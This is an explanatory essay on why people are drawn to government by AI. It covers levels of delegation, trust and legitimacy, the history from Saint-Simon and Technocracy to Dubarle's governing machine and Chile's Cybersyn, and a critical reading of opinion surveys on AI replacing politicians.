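# Why people are tempted to let AI govern instead of elected politicians

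## What is algorithmic government, and where does the wish for it come from?

Algorithmic government is government in which software makes or largely settles decisions that officials or elected politicians used to make. The software may follow rules that a programmer wrote, or it may be artificial intelligence (AI) in the current sense, a system that learns from data how to reach a goal its makers have set. Public bodies already use AI for fairly modest tasks. The political scientist Pascal König (2022) notes in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that they use it to forecast how much health care people will need, try to predict domestic violence and pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent. Finance ministries run simulations to help plan policy, and in one Tokyo district an AI has stood for mayor.

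Some citizens, officials and AI developers would like software to take over much more than this, because they think it would govern better than fallible politicians do. This wish is older than the computer, and over two centuries its supporters have placed their hopes in industrialists, then engineers, then calculating machines. Each time, they began by complaining about how politics worked. But people who argue about "letting AI decide" often mean quite different arrangements, so this section defines the terms first.

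Delegation means formally giving a decision to another person or system, with or without the power to take it back. Deference means accepting a system's judgment in place of one's own, or one's representatives', without assessing its merits. A minister who signs whatever a computer recommends is deferring to it completely, even if no law has delegated the decision. If she tests the assumptions behind its forecast before following it, she is not deferring, even if she reaches the same conclusion.

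### Five levels of delegation

Suppose a city council has to divide a housing budget between repairing old flats, building new ones and helping tenants with rent. It could give software any of five roles.

1. The AI advises. It forecasts what each split would do to rents and waiting lists, and the councillors choose.
2. The AI drafts. It writes the whole budget, which the councillors can amend, and no money moves until they vote.
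3. The AI decides subject to review. Its budget takes effect unless the council or an appeals body stops it within, say, thirty days.
4. The AI decides alone. The council has laid down what the system should aim at and how much it may spend, and no person looks at the individual budgets. The council can still repeal the arrangement.
5. The AI holds the office. It has the powers of the council itself, including the power to settle what the housing budget is for.

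König's survey research uses a coarser, three-step scale: AI in public administration, AI that assists political decisions, and AI that replaces political decision-making. That scale suits a questionnaire, but it doesn't separate how much authority the AI has from how much is at stake. For example, a city could let software decide on parking permits by itself but only advise on housing.

Moving an AI from drafting to deciding subject to review changes what happens when people do nothing. A council that ignores a draft budget has no budget, but if the AI has decided the budget subject to review, it takes effect unless the council intervenes. Because busy people ignore many things, this step may shift more real power than its wording suggests. Formal powers can also overstate how much control a council has, since councillors who adopt every draft unread keep all their powers without using them.

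König, following the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, argues that AI optimises towards an objective somebody has already defined, whereas much of democratic politics is working out what the objective should be. A housing budget, for example, could aim to produce the most homes per euro, get families out of hostels fastest, or keep old neighbourhoods together. An elected body can still choose between these aims up to the fourth level, at least in principle, but not at the fifth. Even at the first level, whoever chooses the measure a program uses to rank options has already made part of the political decision.

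### What people mean by trust

Discussions of algorithmic government tend to ask whether people "trust" AI, a word that covers at least three attitudes. First, a tenant may believe that the housing system is competent, for example that it predicts which roofs will leak better than the council's surveyor does. Second, she may believe that its aims are good. For ordinary software, this is a belief about the people who built it, chose its objective and pay for it. For a system that acts more independently, it is also a belief about the goals the system actually pursues. Third, she may be willing to let the system decide.

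She can hold any of these views without the others. She might think the system is accurate and honestly designed and still want a councillor she can vote out. There is some evidence that people reason this way. König cites a 2020 German study by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich on the use of AI in European Union decision-making, which concluded that people may find AI unacceptable even where it delivers better results. Conversely, a tenant who thinks the software is mediocre may still let it decide the budget because she thinks the council is worse, in which case her support reflects her opinion of the council rather than admiration for the software.

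Trust also depends on the task. In the research König reviews, people rate AI most highly for technical work, sometimes above human experts, and show no general trust or distrust of AI across uses. A person's trust in AI to translate or play chess is therefore weak evidence of how they would feel about AI setting rents.

### Why people accept a government's decisions

Political scientists have names for the different reasons people accept a government even when they dislike some of its decisions. König uses three of these terms, two from Fritz Scharpf and one from Vivien Schmidt. Input legitimacy is acceptance of a government because its decisions reflect what citizens want. Output legitimacy is acceptance because its decisions have good results. Throughput legitimacy is acceptance because it makes decisions in an open, fair and accountable way. A government might earn input legitimacy for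 its housing budget by following what residents voted for, output legitimacy by shortening the waiting list, and throughput legitimacy by letting residents see the reasoning, object to it and get a proper answer.

The case for algorithmic government rests mostly on the results it would deliver. König thinks the tension with democracy begins with this focus on results. On this account, an AI system finds the best decision for a given objective, and officials who let it guide or replace politics put effectiveness ahead of citizens' preferences. If people come to believe that a best answer exists and that the machine has found it, debate starts to look like a waste of time, and there seems to be nothing left to contest. This weakens contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed.

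*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from universities and AI companies, is more hopeful about the input side. It raises the same worry that AI could reduce human accountability, but it also points out that language models could take in the opinions of very large numbers of people, in their own words, which might help voters who feel that politicians ignore them. Both views can be right, because they fit different levels of delegation. A system that summarises ten thousand residents' letters for the council adds to input legitimacy. If the system also sets the budget, it may have just as much information about what residents want, but residents have lost their means of insisting on it.

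Output can be judged by average accuracy, which is how often a system is right across all its cases, or by reliability, which is how consistently it performs acceptably, including in unusual cases. Suppose 1,000 people apply for rent support, and 40 of them have unusual circumstances, such as irregular earnings or papers from abroad. Officials make 30 mistakes, spread evenly, so every kind of applicant faces a 3 per cent risk of error. Software makes only 20 mistakes, but all of them affect the 40 unusual applicants. The software is more accurate on average (98 per cent against 97), but it is wrong about half of the unusual applicants. A system can also perform well for years and then fail badly because interest rates or migration have changed. People who praise a machine's results may mean either property, but the figures they quote are usually averages.

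### From idle nobles to engineers

Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825), a French social thinker, hoped that administration would one day replace rule over people. Those who understood industry would manage it for the common benefit, leaving princes little to command. *Henri de Saint-Simon* (2018), an online essay on his late writings, explains that he objected to nobles and priests holding power while doing no useful work. He later conceded that both classes had served some purpose in the past. In many of those late writings he advised the king and other influential people on how to run the government, so he did not expect voters to bring the change about.

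Saint-Simon's followers founded a religion in his name. The editor's preface to *Saint-Simon*, a French selection of his texts, credits the disciples of 1825 to 1832 with working to improve the lot of the poorest class, but describes their religion as extravagant and as having nothing in common with the secular, scientific morality he had preached. Their leader, Prosper Enfantin, took on the role of pope, according to the Catholic Encyclopedia on New Advent, and in 1832 a court sent him to prison.

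In the United States, people placed a similar hope in engineers. A Californian engineer coined the word "technocracy" in 1919, and it now means rule by people chosen for their expertise rather than elected. The economist Thorstein Veblen supplied much of the reasoning. He argued that the financiers who controlled industry deliberately limited production to keep prices profitable, and he imagined a "soviet of technicians" that would run the factories at full capacity instead. Howard Scott, a self-described engineer, turned these ideas into a movement in 1932, during the Great Depression, when factories were idle, workers were unemployed, and the existing parties seemed to have no remedy.

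Scott proposed to abolish money and prices. Engineers would measure all the energy that North America used. Each person would receive a fixed number of energy certificates and exchange them for goods according to the energy used to make each item. Scott held that no political method of making decisions could cope with a continent that ran on advanced technology. His sometime ally Harold Loeb promised that people would work about four hours a day, four days a week. The plan was a sensation for a few months, and the *New York Times* printed more than a hundred articles about it between December 1932 and February 1933.

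American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* lists several objections that critics soon raised. Nobody could say how to measure the energy in a service business, and the certificates looked like another price system under a new name. The most important objection here is political: there was no clear reason why engineers with complete power would be less self-interested than anyone else. Scott had little to offer in reply. A rambling speech on national radio in January 1933 badly damaged him, reporters dug into his credentials, and the American Engineering Council denounced the movement as a pseudo-scientific hoax. Historians disagree about how many supporters it then lost to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Those who stayed wore grey uniforms and saluted Scott as Chief Engineer, making this the second plan to replace rulers with knowledge that ended in devotion to one man.

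### The governing machine

The objection about self-interest applies to engineers because they are people, but not obviously to calculating machines, which had only just come into existence by the late 1940s.

On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). The book, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, had come out two months earlier and gave its name to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Mathieu Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*, a history of the article and its reception, that hardly any machine then deserved to be called a computer. Even so, Dubarle wrote that one might dream of a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that would make up for what politics plainly lacked.

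In the French text, which the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), he calls the heads and customary apparatus of politics inadequate, meaning politicians and their institutions. When Wiener quoted the passage in English, he made it about the inadequacy of the human brain in dealing with political machinery. This changes the remedy, because a country can replace poor leaders and reform poor institutions without a computer, but if the fault lies in the brain itself, only something other than a brain will help.

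In Dubarle's account, the machine would collect information, for instance on production and markets, and combine it with the average psychology of the population and the measures available to the government to calculate the most probable course of events. It would work with probabilities throughout, as the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns already did. To choose a policy, it would treat government as a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, with the state as the best-informed player and the only one coordinating all the others. Any other player would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the state's plan, without the state having to use force.

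Dubarle did not think this was close, "perhaps fortunately". One difficulty was the volume of data. A deeper one was stability, since the rules of human affairs change while people play, partly because people react to each result. His example was the American presidential election a few weeks earlier, which the Gallup poll had got wrong. In present terms, this is a worry about reliability, because a forecast can do well on average and still fail when people change their behaviour. Dubarle thought the predictions could hold only if most of the players were ignorant enough for skilled ones to exploit, or were willing to leave their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges. The second condition is deference, which would be the cause of the machine's accuracy rather than a response to it. He expected the result to be a world state that used deliberate injustice to secure statistical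 happiness for the masses, and he called it worse than hell for any clear mind.

Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (revised edition, 1954). He feared that one person or group would use the machine to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods so narrow that a machine might as well have invented them. He did not fear that the machine itself would seize control of humanity, because he thought it far too crude. That judgment was about the computers of his day and is now dated, but his two fears do not depend on how capable the machine is. They apply even if the machine has no interests of its own, as people hope, because its owner does.

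Wiener also warned about responsibility. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn may not decide as its owners would have. In either case, Wiener wrote, a man who passes his responsibility to the machine without understanding this will "cast his responsibility to the winds". He said the same of bureaus, armies and corporations that use people as cogs, so he was not arguing that human government was safe as it stood.

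Nobody built the governing machine. By September 1950 Dubarle himself saw less urgency. Triclot quotes him telling readers of the review *Esprit* that the means for a scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. In the same issue the editor, Albert Béguin, was still using Dubarle's original article to attack technocrats. Triclot argues that the nightmare had a practical side, because French designers already thought of computers as tools for running organisations. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French project, modelled the structure of his machine on an office of human calculators. The project ended in 1952 without producing a computer.

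### Chile's control room

The nearest anyone came to a governing machine in the following decades was Chile's Project Cybersyn, which was much more modest. In 1970 Chileans elected Salvador Allende, a socialist who wanted to transform the economy by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, faster than it could learn to manage them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to the management of firms. Beer came in November. The historian Eden Medina describes what they built in *Project Cybersyn*, which she adapted from her 2011 book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*.

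This time the complaint was that government was too slow. Officials gathered figures monthly or yearly and compiled them into long printed reports, so a problem had often grown by the time a minister learned of it. Beer wanted a government in which "competent information is free to act", with expert knowledge guiding policy instead of bureaucratic manoeuvring. The team improvised the equipment, using spare time on one mainframe at the national computer centre and 400 unused telex machines, which send typed messages over a network, found in a state company's storage. Factories were to send in production figures every day. Researchers would choose which indicators to watch at each plant and set a normal range for each. Software would then distinguish passing blips from the start of a trend, so that officials could focus on the industries that needed attention. The design also included an economic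 simulator and an operations room where people would look at the results and decide what to do.

Cybersyn sits at the first level on the scale of delegation. It was meant to advise, and Beer wanted factory workers to help design the models and to control how the government used the system. Its most important service was letting officials across the country talk to one another, rather than prediction. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972 to bring the economy to a halt, the government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to send fuel, raw materials and trucks where people needed them most. By Beer's estimate, the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina credits it with helping the government survive the strike.

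Flores and Beer drew different lessons. Beer now wanted to extend the system from production to distribution and consumption. Flores still thought it useful but had concluded that even a finished Cybersyn could do nothing about runaway inflation, the loss of foreign credit, falling copper prices, hoarding or the threat of violence. These were conflicts over who should own and run the country, and better information would not settle them. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died that day, and the project ended with his government.

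The online notebook entry *Project Cybersyn* (2022), which shares its title with Medina's article, attributes Cybersyn's cult following among present-day socialists largely to the glamour of the control-room photographs and an aura of martyrdom. The entry was written to establish what the system had actually done. The team had completed only a prototype of the room, and much of the permanent software still depended on studies of each factory. Because of the coup, nobody could find out whether a working version would have helped Chile plan any better.

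## How many people say they would rather be governed by an AI?

In surveys since 2019, the share of people who want an AI to take over political decisions ranges from under 4 per cent to just over half. Much of this spread comes from the wording of the questions. Some pollsters asked whether an AI could decide better than politicians, others asked whether it should take over their powers, and a few let people choose an AI that only helps. Press releases and news reports have sometimes reported the answer to one question as the answer to another.

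### Europe in 2019 and 2021

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* surveyed 2,576 adults in eight European countries in January 2019, using an online panel run by SurveyMonkey. It asked how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". Overall, 25 per cent were somewhat or totally in favour, with support ranging from 19 per cent in Portugal to 43 per cent in the Netherlands.

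IE University's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, presented this as a preference for AI over politicians, although the question had not referred to politicians. Someone could be happy for software to cap electricity prices, for example, and still want an elected government. The overall figure of 25 per cent is also a little odd, because the eight national figures average 29 per cent. Perhaps only the overall figure counts people who skipped the question. On another question in the same survey, 14 per cent gave no answer, and a similar share here would roughly explain the gap.

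In January 2021, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked 2,769 adults in eleven countries, nine of them European, how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm", which would use their data "to maximise your interests". Among Europeans, 51 per cent supported the idea, double the headline figure from two years earlier, when the question was different.

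This question combines two proposals, so a person who wants a smaller parliament but has no strong view on AI might well say yes. It also describes the algorithm as serving the respondent's interests, which a sceptic would doubt. There was no "don't know" option, so people who were unsure had to pick a side. On questions in the same survey that did offer one, between 11 and 41 per cent of Europeans chose it.

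Six countries took part in both surveys:

| Country | 2019: in favour of letting an AI make important decisions | 2021: in favour of fewer members of parliament and an algorithm in their seats |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

Over two years, support rose by 40 points in Spain and did not move in Britain or the Netherlands. The change in the survey question probably explains this better than a change in Spaniards' views of AI. The new question let people vote against their members of parliament, which seems to have appealed to Spaniards and Italians far more than to the British. The two surveys also used different panels, which may account for some of the change.

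Another part of the 2021 survey supports this. After telling people that AI is often more accurate than humans, the researchers asked whether they would rather have a person or an AI make various decisions that directly affected them. Only 30 per cent of Europeans chose the AI for decisions about their welfare payments, and 25 per cent for a mortgage. So more people would give an algorithm seats in parliament than would let it decide on their own mortgage. One possible explanation is that the parliamentary proposal is less drastic than it sounds. An algorithm with a tenth of the seats would hold an office, the highest of the five levels of delegation, but the human members could always outvote it, whereas an AI that decides on a mortgage does so alone. Both explanations could be true, but under either one, the 51 per cent doesn't measure how many Europeans want an AI to govern them.

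Outside these six countries, support was 56 per cent in Estonia, 55 per cent in Poland, 47 per cent in Sweden, 40 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent in China. Over 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, while most of those over 55 were against. The researchers had found no significant age difference in 2019.

The European figure matches a simple average of the nine national results, which would give Estonia as much weight as Germany. Weighting by population would lower it to about 50 per cent. With only around 250 respondents per country, the survey can't show whether a majority of Europeans supported even this proposal. IE University titled its press release *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, although the question had mentioned neither robots nor replacing the whole parliament. CNBC was more careful, writing in a report carried by NBC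 Washington that most Europeans would like to see "some" of their MPs replaced.

### A poll of young American voters

The most sweeping proposal came from the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, and the pollster Rasmussen Reports. They surveyed 1,496 likely voters under 40 between 31 October and 2 November 2025 (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2025). The pollster first told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with how effective government officials, agencies and politicians are. It then asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give "an advanced AI system the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions".

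In reply, 41 per cent said they would support this, 49 per cent were opposed and 10 per cent were not sure. In answer to further questions with similar introductions, 36 per cent favoured letting an AI determine individual rights and 35 per cent favoured giving it control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war.

The introduction to the question gives people a reason to say yes but none to say no. People also learn from it that others share their complaint, which makes a radical answer easier to give. To measure how many percentage points this added, the pollster would have needed to ask half the sample the question without the introduction. The Washington Times (2025) left out the sentence about unhappy Americans when it quoted the question, so its readers could not see the bias.

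The sponsor, the Heartland Institute, had no obvious wish to promote government by AI, though an organisation that wants to raise an alarm also gains from a high number. Its press release, *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025), called the poll "shocking". 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds* reported that Donald Kendal, who directs the centre that commissioned the poll, warned of an "AI strong man mentality" among the young.

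Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) found 53 per cent support among people aged 25 to 29 but only 27 per cent among those aged 35 to 39, so the 41 per cent figure probably overstates support among American voters as a whole. The odd political split is another reason for caution. The introduction appeals to people unhappy with the government, yet 57 per cent of those who strongly approved of President Trump's performance supported the proposal, compared with 24 per cent of those who strongly disapproved.

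Of the strong approvers, 54 per cent also backed AI control of rights and 52 per cent backed AI control of armies. Among people who called religion very important in their lives, 48 per cent would let an AI determine rights that include religious practice, compared with 22 per cent of those who called it not at all important. These groups may be more comfortable with a single strong authority, but these figures can't confirm that. Some respondents in any poll agree with most of what a pollster proposes, especially if they are answering quickly, and that would produce a similar pattern.

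### Thinking an AI would decide better, and still not wanting it to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs regular online surveys called Global Dialogues, in which participants answer questions and vote on each other's reasons. The ninth round, in 2026, had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants were more urban and more comfortable online than the world's population as a whole, and 67 per cent were under 35. The project warns that this is not a nationally representative poll.

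In this group, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when the project asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides for them. A human who decides for them was the choice of 8.4 per cent, and 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

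These results are compatible because one question compares AI with politicians, while the other compares it with a wider set of arrangements, including people deciding for themselves. Even if everyone in the 3.7 per cent also rated AI above their representatives, about nine in ten of those who rated it higher still preferred some other arrangement. A woman who has a low opinion of her representatives may think that an AI would do better than they do, and that she would do better still if an AI explained the issues to her. Like the tenant with the housing system, she can think the AI competent without being willing to let it decide.

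The 3.7 per cent figure doesn't show the true level of support for government by AI, though, and the 36.6 per cent still deserves to be taken seriously. National politics rarely lets people decide for themselves. A parliament passes far more laws than any citizen could study, even with help, so in practice someone else nearly always decides. Only 8.4 per cent wanted a human to decide for them, which clearly doesn't mean that only one person in twelve accepts representative government. The project didn't ask people to choose between an AI and the present parliament, but if those were the only options, some of the people who rate AI more highly might choose the AI.

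A third of participants (33.0 per cent) would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than sit through a longer meeting in person. Only 13.5 per cent would let new policy or rules be based on common ground identified by an AI, and 9.5 per cent would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place. Participants were more willing to let AI apply rules than help make them, and most wanted to keep it out of lawmaking even assuming it was more accurate than humans.

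Many respondents were still open to AI's help with community decisions. More chose an AI (47.8 per cent) than a human (28.0 per cent) for help with decisions about local spending. And 77.2 per cent thought they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if an AI gave them a personal report on what it would mean for their household.

The Collective Intelligence Project has asked since early 2025 whether AI could make better decisions than elected representatives, and the answers have hardly changed. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 38 per cent agreed in the sixth round, in August 2025. In the same round, about eight in ten participants wanted AI systems that handle money or health matters to ask permission before acting, even if this made them slower. AI models improved a great deal between rounds, so the steady result suggests that better technology doesn't quickly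 win people over, at least among those who take online studies.

### What the 58 per cent measured

Sources disagree about what a figure of 58 per cent from the project's 2025 rounds measures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary of the year, and its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* both claim that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. In Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, Lena Slachmuijlder reports that 58 per cent of the 1,052 participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so.

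Slachmuijlder's version is almost certainly the right one. Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says the project asked people how much they trusted chatbots and other groups, such as faith leaders, to act in their best interests. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports only the chatbot rating, with 56.6 per cent trust and 15.5 per cent distrust. Alexander Gunz, a fund manager, quotes the ratings in another form, with 87 per cent for family doctors, 57 per cent for chatbots and 33 per cent for elected politicians (Gunz (2026), in *Computer says yes*). The chatbot figure is close to 58 per cent in every account, and none of them describes asking people to compare chatbots with politicians directly.

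One of these claims can be true without the other. Suppose 58 out of 100 people trust their chatbot and 28 trust elected officials. If all 28 also trust the chatbot, 30 people trust only the chatbot. If none of them do, all 58 trust only the chatbot. People who trust both, or neither, may still trust one more than the other. So at least 30 people in 100 trust the chatbot more, but the actual number could be below or above 58. The project publishes its dataset, so comparing each person's two ratings could show how many do.

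A consistent minority of 37 or 38 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives, but the snapshot also states that the global public "consistently reported" this view.

Even when stated correctly, the 58 per cent figure shows only how many people think a chatbot has good intentions, not how many would give it power. A chatbot that helps someone write a letter has had little opportunity to act against their interests, whereas an official may already have raised their taxes. Agnew found that only 34.6 per cent trusted the companies that make AI. A government chatbot would probably come from one of those companies, so people might trust it less once it was in office.

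### Surveys that let people choose assistance

Most people seem to prefer that AI help a person who still decides, but yes-or-no questions about replacing politicians leave out that option. König's three-step scale includes it. A team led from Rutgers University did something similar for decisions about individuals. They surveyed 5,154 American adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The sample was not random, but they used quotas and weights to match it to the population.

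According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would let it assist (34 per cent for hiring and 26 per cent for parole), but 45 to 54 per cent wanted no AI at all in each of these decisions. Most respondents (72 per cent) had used at least one major AI tool and 27 per cent used AI every day, so unfamiliarity with the technology does not explain their answers.

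Legislators make none of these decisions, so the Rutgers results don't contradict the Heartland poll's 41 per cent, but they make it harder to take that figure literally. It would be odd to refuse an AI the final say on one person's loan but give it control of most public policy, including lending law. Some people may well hold both views, because a loan refusal hurts an identifiable person while a policy feels abstract. Age also explains part of the difference, because the Heartland poll excluded everyone over 39. But the most obvious difference is that the Rutgers respondents could choose an option between full AI control and none.

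Haesevoets and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They ran three studies of how much weight British respondents thought AI should have in public decisions. Respondents wanted it to have considerably less than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to give these people input and advice. They found AI more suitable for decisions that were not ideologically charged. They also thought it added less to a decision's legitimacy than any of the human groups did, and what it did add was mainly output legitimacy, which comes from good results.

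Asking how much weight AI should have lets respondents give it a small share, which a for-or-against question doesn't allow. The result shows that people who want AI to have only a minor role don't necessarily want it excluded entirely.

In the TrustTracker research team's surveys about members of parliament, people in Britain and Japan drew the same line. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that they were open to members using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions to machines. Some politicians object even to modest uses. The Conservative member of parliament Tom Tugendhat has criticised colleagues for drafting their speeches with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, arguing that representatives should not outsource their judgment. Having AI draft a speech is only the second level of delegation, but a member who reads the draft out unchanged is deferring to the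 software, and voters may be unable to tell.

### Better at thinking than the president

In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI currently thinks better or worse than various people. *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports that 52 per cent said AI was better at thinking than Trump and 19 per cent said it was worse. The figures were 51 and 17 per cent for Joe Biden, 45 and 22 for Kamala Harris, 43 and 19 for JD Vance, and 37 and 27 for Barack Obama.

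Yet the same people were almost evenly divided on whether AI thinks better than the average person, with 33 per cent saying better and 29 per cent worse. Many respondents were probably using the questions about politicians to express what they thought of them, since the answers, taken literally, put most recent presidents and vice-presidents well below the average American. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate AI above Trump and Vance, and Republicans were more likely to rate it above the Democrats on the list.

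YouGov didn't ask whether AI should govern, but a few months earlier, between 31 March and 2 April, it had asked 1,099 American adults a closer question, which was how much they trusted AI to make certain kinds of decisions. Only 23 per cent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 per cent trusted it not much or not at all (YouGov, 2026). For unbiased decisions, 32 per cent trusted it at least a fair amount. The two polls used different samples from the same kind of panel, so the comparison is rough, but a person can easily think that AI is cleverer than the president without trusting it to make ethical decisions.

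### What the wording and the samples allow

Most of these surveys relied on people who had volunteered for online panels, so the percentages are limited evidence about whole populations. Published margins of error, such as Rasmussen's 3 points, cover only the chance variation in a random sample, not the possibility that people who join panels think differently about technology from those who don't.

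The ninth Global Dialogue's sample was young, with 67 per cent under 35, but recruiting people who earn money from online tasks may have biased its results more. These people probably use AI more than their neighbours of the same age, and weighting by age would not correct for that. The age effect could be small. For example, suppose that 40 per cent of people under 35 and 30 per cent of older people think AI would decide better than their representatives. The sample would then give a figure of about 37 per cent, about 3 points above the true figure of 34 per cent in a population where 40 per cent of adults were under 35.

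Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, because the same people answered both questions. The gap between 36.6 and 3.7 per cent in the Global Dialogue is therefore better evidence than the difference between the Heartland and Rutgers polls, which surveyed different people about different decisions. The same people also answered both questions in the European survey, where they were more willing to give an algorithm seats in parliament than control of their mortgages. Each of these contrasts suggests that a low opinion of politicians raises support for AI as an alternative to them, and that this support shrinks when people consider decisions about their own lives or can keep the decision for themselves.

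The evidence supports a modest estimate. In the Collective Intelligence Project's online samples, somewhat more than a third of people believe AI could make better decisions than their representatives, and this share was stable from 2025 to 2026. When respondents can choose an AI that assists, fewer than one in ten want it to decide alone. A yes-or-no proposal to replace lawmakers can attract much more support, particularly among the young and when the pollster begins by criticising politicians. Judging by their published questions, none of these pollsters asked people to choose between an elected parliament and an AI with the same powers while telling them who would run the AI and how voters could remove it. The number of people who would rather be governed by an AI is therefore still unknown.

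## Does disappointment with politicians explain the preference?

A common explanation for the appeal of government by AI is that politicians have let people down. Someone who has watched successive governments break promises and put off hard decisions may feel that almost anything would be an improvement, and an AI at least has no donors to please and no election to win. Disappointment is widespread. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its member countries. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that an average of 40 per cent had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43 per cent had little or none.

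If disappointment with politicians explains the preference, support for AI should be strongest among the people least satisfied with politics and in the countries where trust is lowest. People should also want AI most for the decisions they think politicians handle worst. In the OECD survey, many people thought better of how government deals with them day to day than of its decisions on complex, long-term policy, and they tended to trust the civil service more than the national government. A disappointed public should therefore want AI to replace ministers but be fairly content to keep civil servants.

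### What Germans would hand over to an AI

In Germany, König found the opposite. He surveyed 1,115 people aged 18 to 74 from an online panel, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use. They read a short description of AI with some real examples from outside politics, and then rated six possible uses on a five-point scale:

1. carrying out routine administrative tasks
2. carrying out complex administrative tasks
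3. informing political decisions, for example in ministries
4. helping members of parliament to decide
5. taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take
6. standing for election

On average, respondents rated only routine administration above the midpoint, and support for the last two uses was very low. About one in ten, though, gave AI a score of three or more at this highest level.

People may be more cautious about AI when more is at stake, but disappointment could still push some of them towards replacing politicians. To test this, König asked people how satisfied they were with the way democracy works in Germany, whether they felt that politicians represented them, and how much they trusted five institutions, including parliament and the political parties. He then used a regression to estimate how support for AI varies with each attitude among people who are alike in the others.

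Disappointment with politicians mattered little in König's results. People who were less satisfied with democracy were slightly more willing to let AI replace politicians, but low trust in institutions and feeling badly represented made no detectable difference. When König tested each measure of discontent separately, low trust was also weakly linked to this willingness, about as strongly as dissatisfaction was. These two weak links are his only evidence that disappointment explains the preference.

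What people wanted from democracy mattered more. König measured support for five views of how it should work:

| View of democracy | Support for AI replacing politicians among people who hold it |
|---|---|
| Liberal: different views compete, and people can keep challenging decisions | Lower (the strongest link) |
| Populist: politicians should directly carry out the one true will of the people | Lower |
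| Technocratic: experts should find the best decision | No clear difference |
| Majoritarian-relativist: all opinions are equally valid, and government should give people whatever they currently want | Higher |
| Post-democratic: professional politicians should get on with governing and not bother citizens with it | Higher |

The result for technocratic views is surprising, since the engineers who followed Howard Scott and the admirers of governing machines seem to belong to the same tradition. König suggests that people who say they want experts in charge are thinking of human experts. He also admits that answers to his technocracy questions did not correlate especially well with one another, and one of the questions, used alone, did show a weak positive link. So there may be a small connection that his survey could not measure properly.

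König's finding on populism concerns people who believe that the public has a single will and that politicians should obey it. They have little reason to want a remote system that works out the best policy by itself. Many questionnaires on populism ask whether politicians are corrupt or out of touch, but König left such questions out because he wanted to measure discontent separately. His finding therefore doesn't show that people who are angry with the elite oppose AI.

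These views of democracy were barely related to support for using AI in administration or as an assistant to politicians. General optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of that support. König's full set of measures accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in support for administrative uses and 35 per cent for assistance, but only 16 per cent for replacing politicians, so most of the difference between the few people who would replace politicians and everyone else is still unexplained.

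### Why people can blame politicians and still not fit the theory

Some supporters of AI say that politicians drove them to it, and there is no need to disbelieve them. But disappointment could have contributed to their choice without explaining why they chose AI over other responses. Suppose that 10 per cent of people would let an AI replace politicians, both among those who trust the government and among those who do not. At the OECD's average level of trust, 43 out of every 100 supporters would have little or no trust in government, and they might all sincerely give this as their reason. Yet nine out of ten people who distrusted the government just as much would not let an AI replace politicians. They might stay at home on election day, vote for a new party or demand more referendums.

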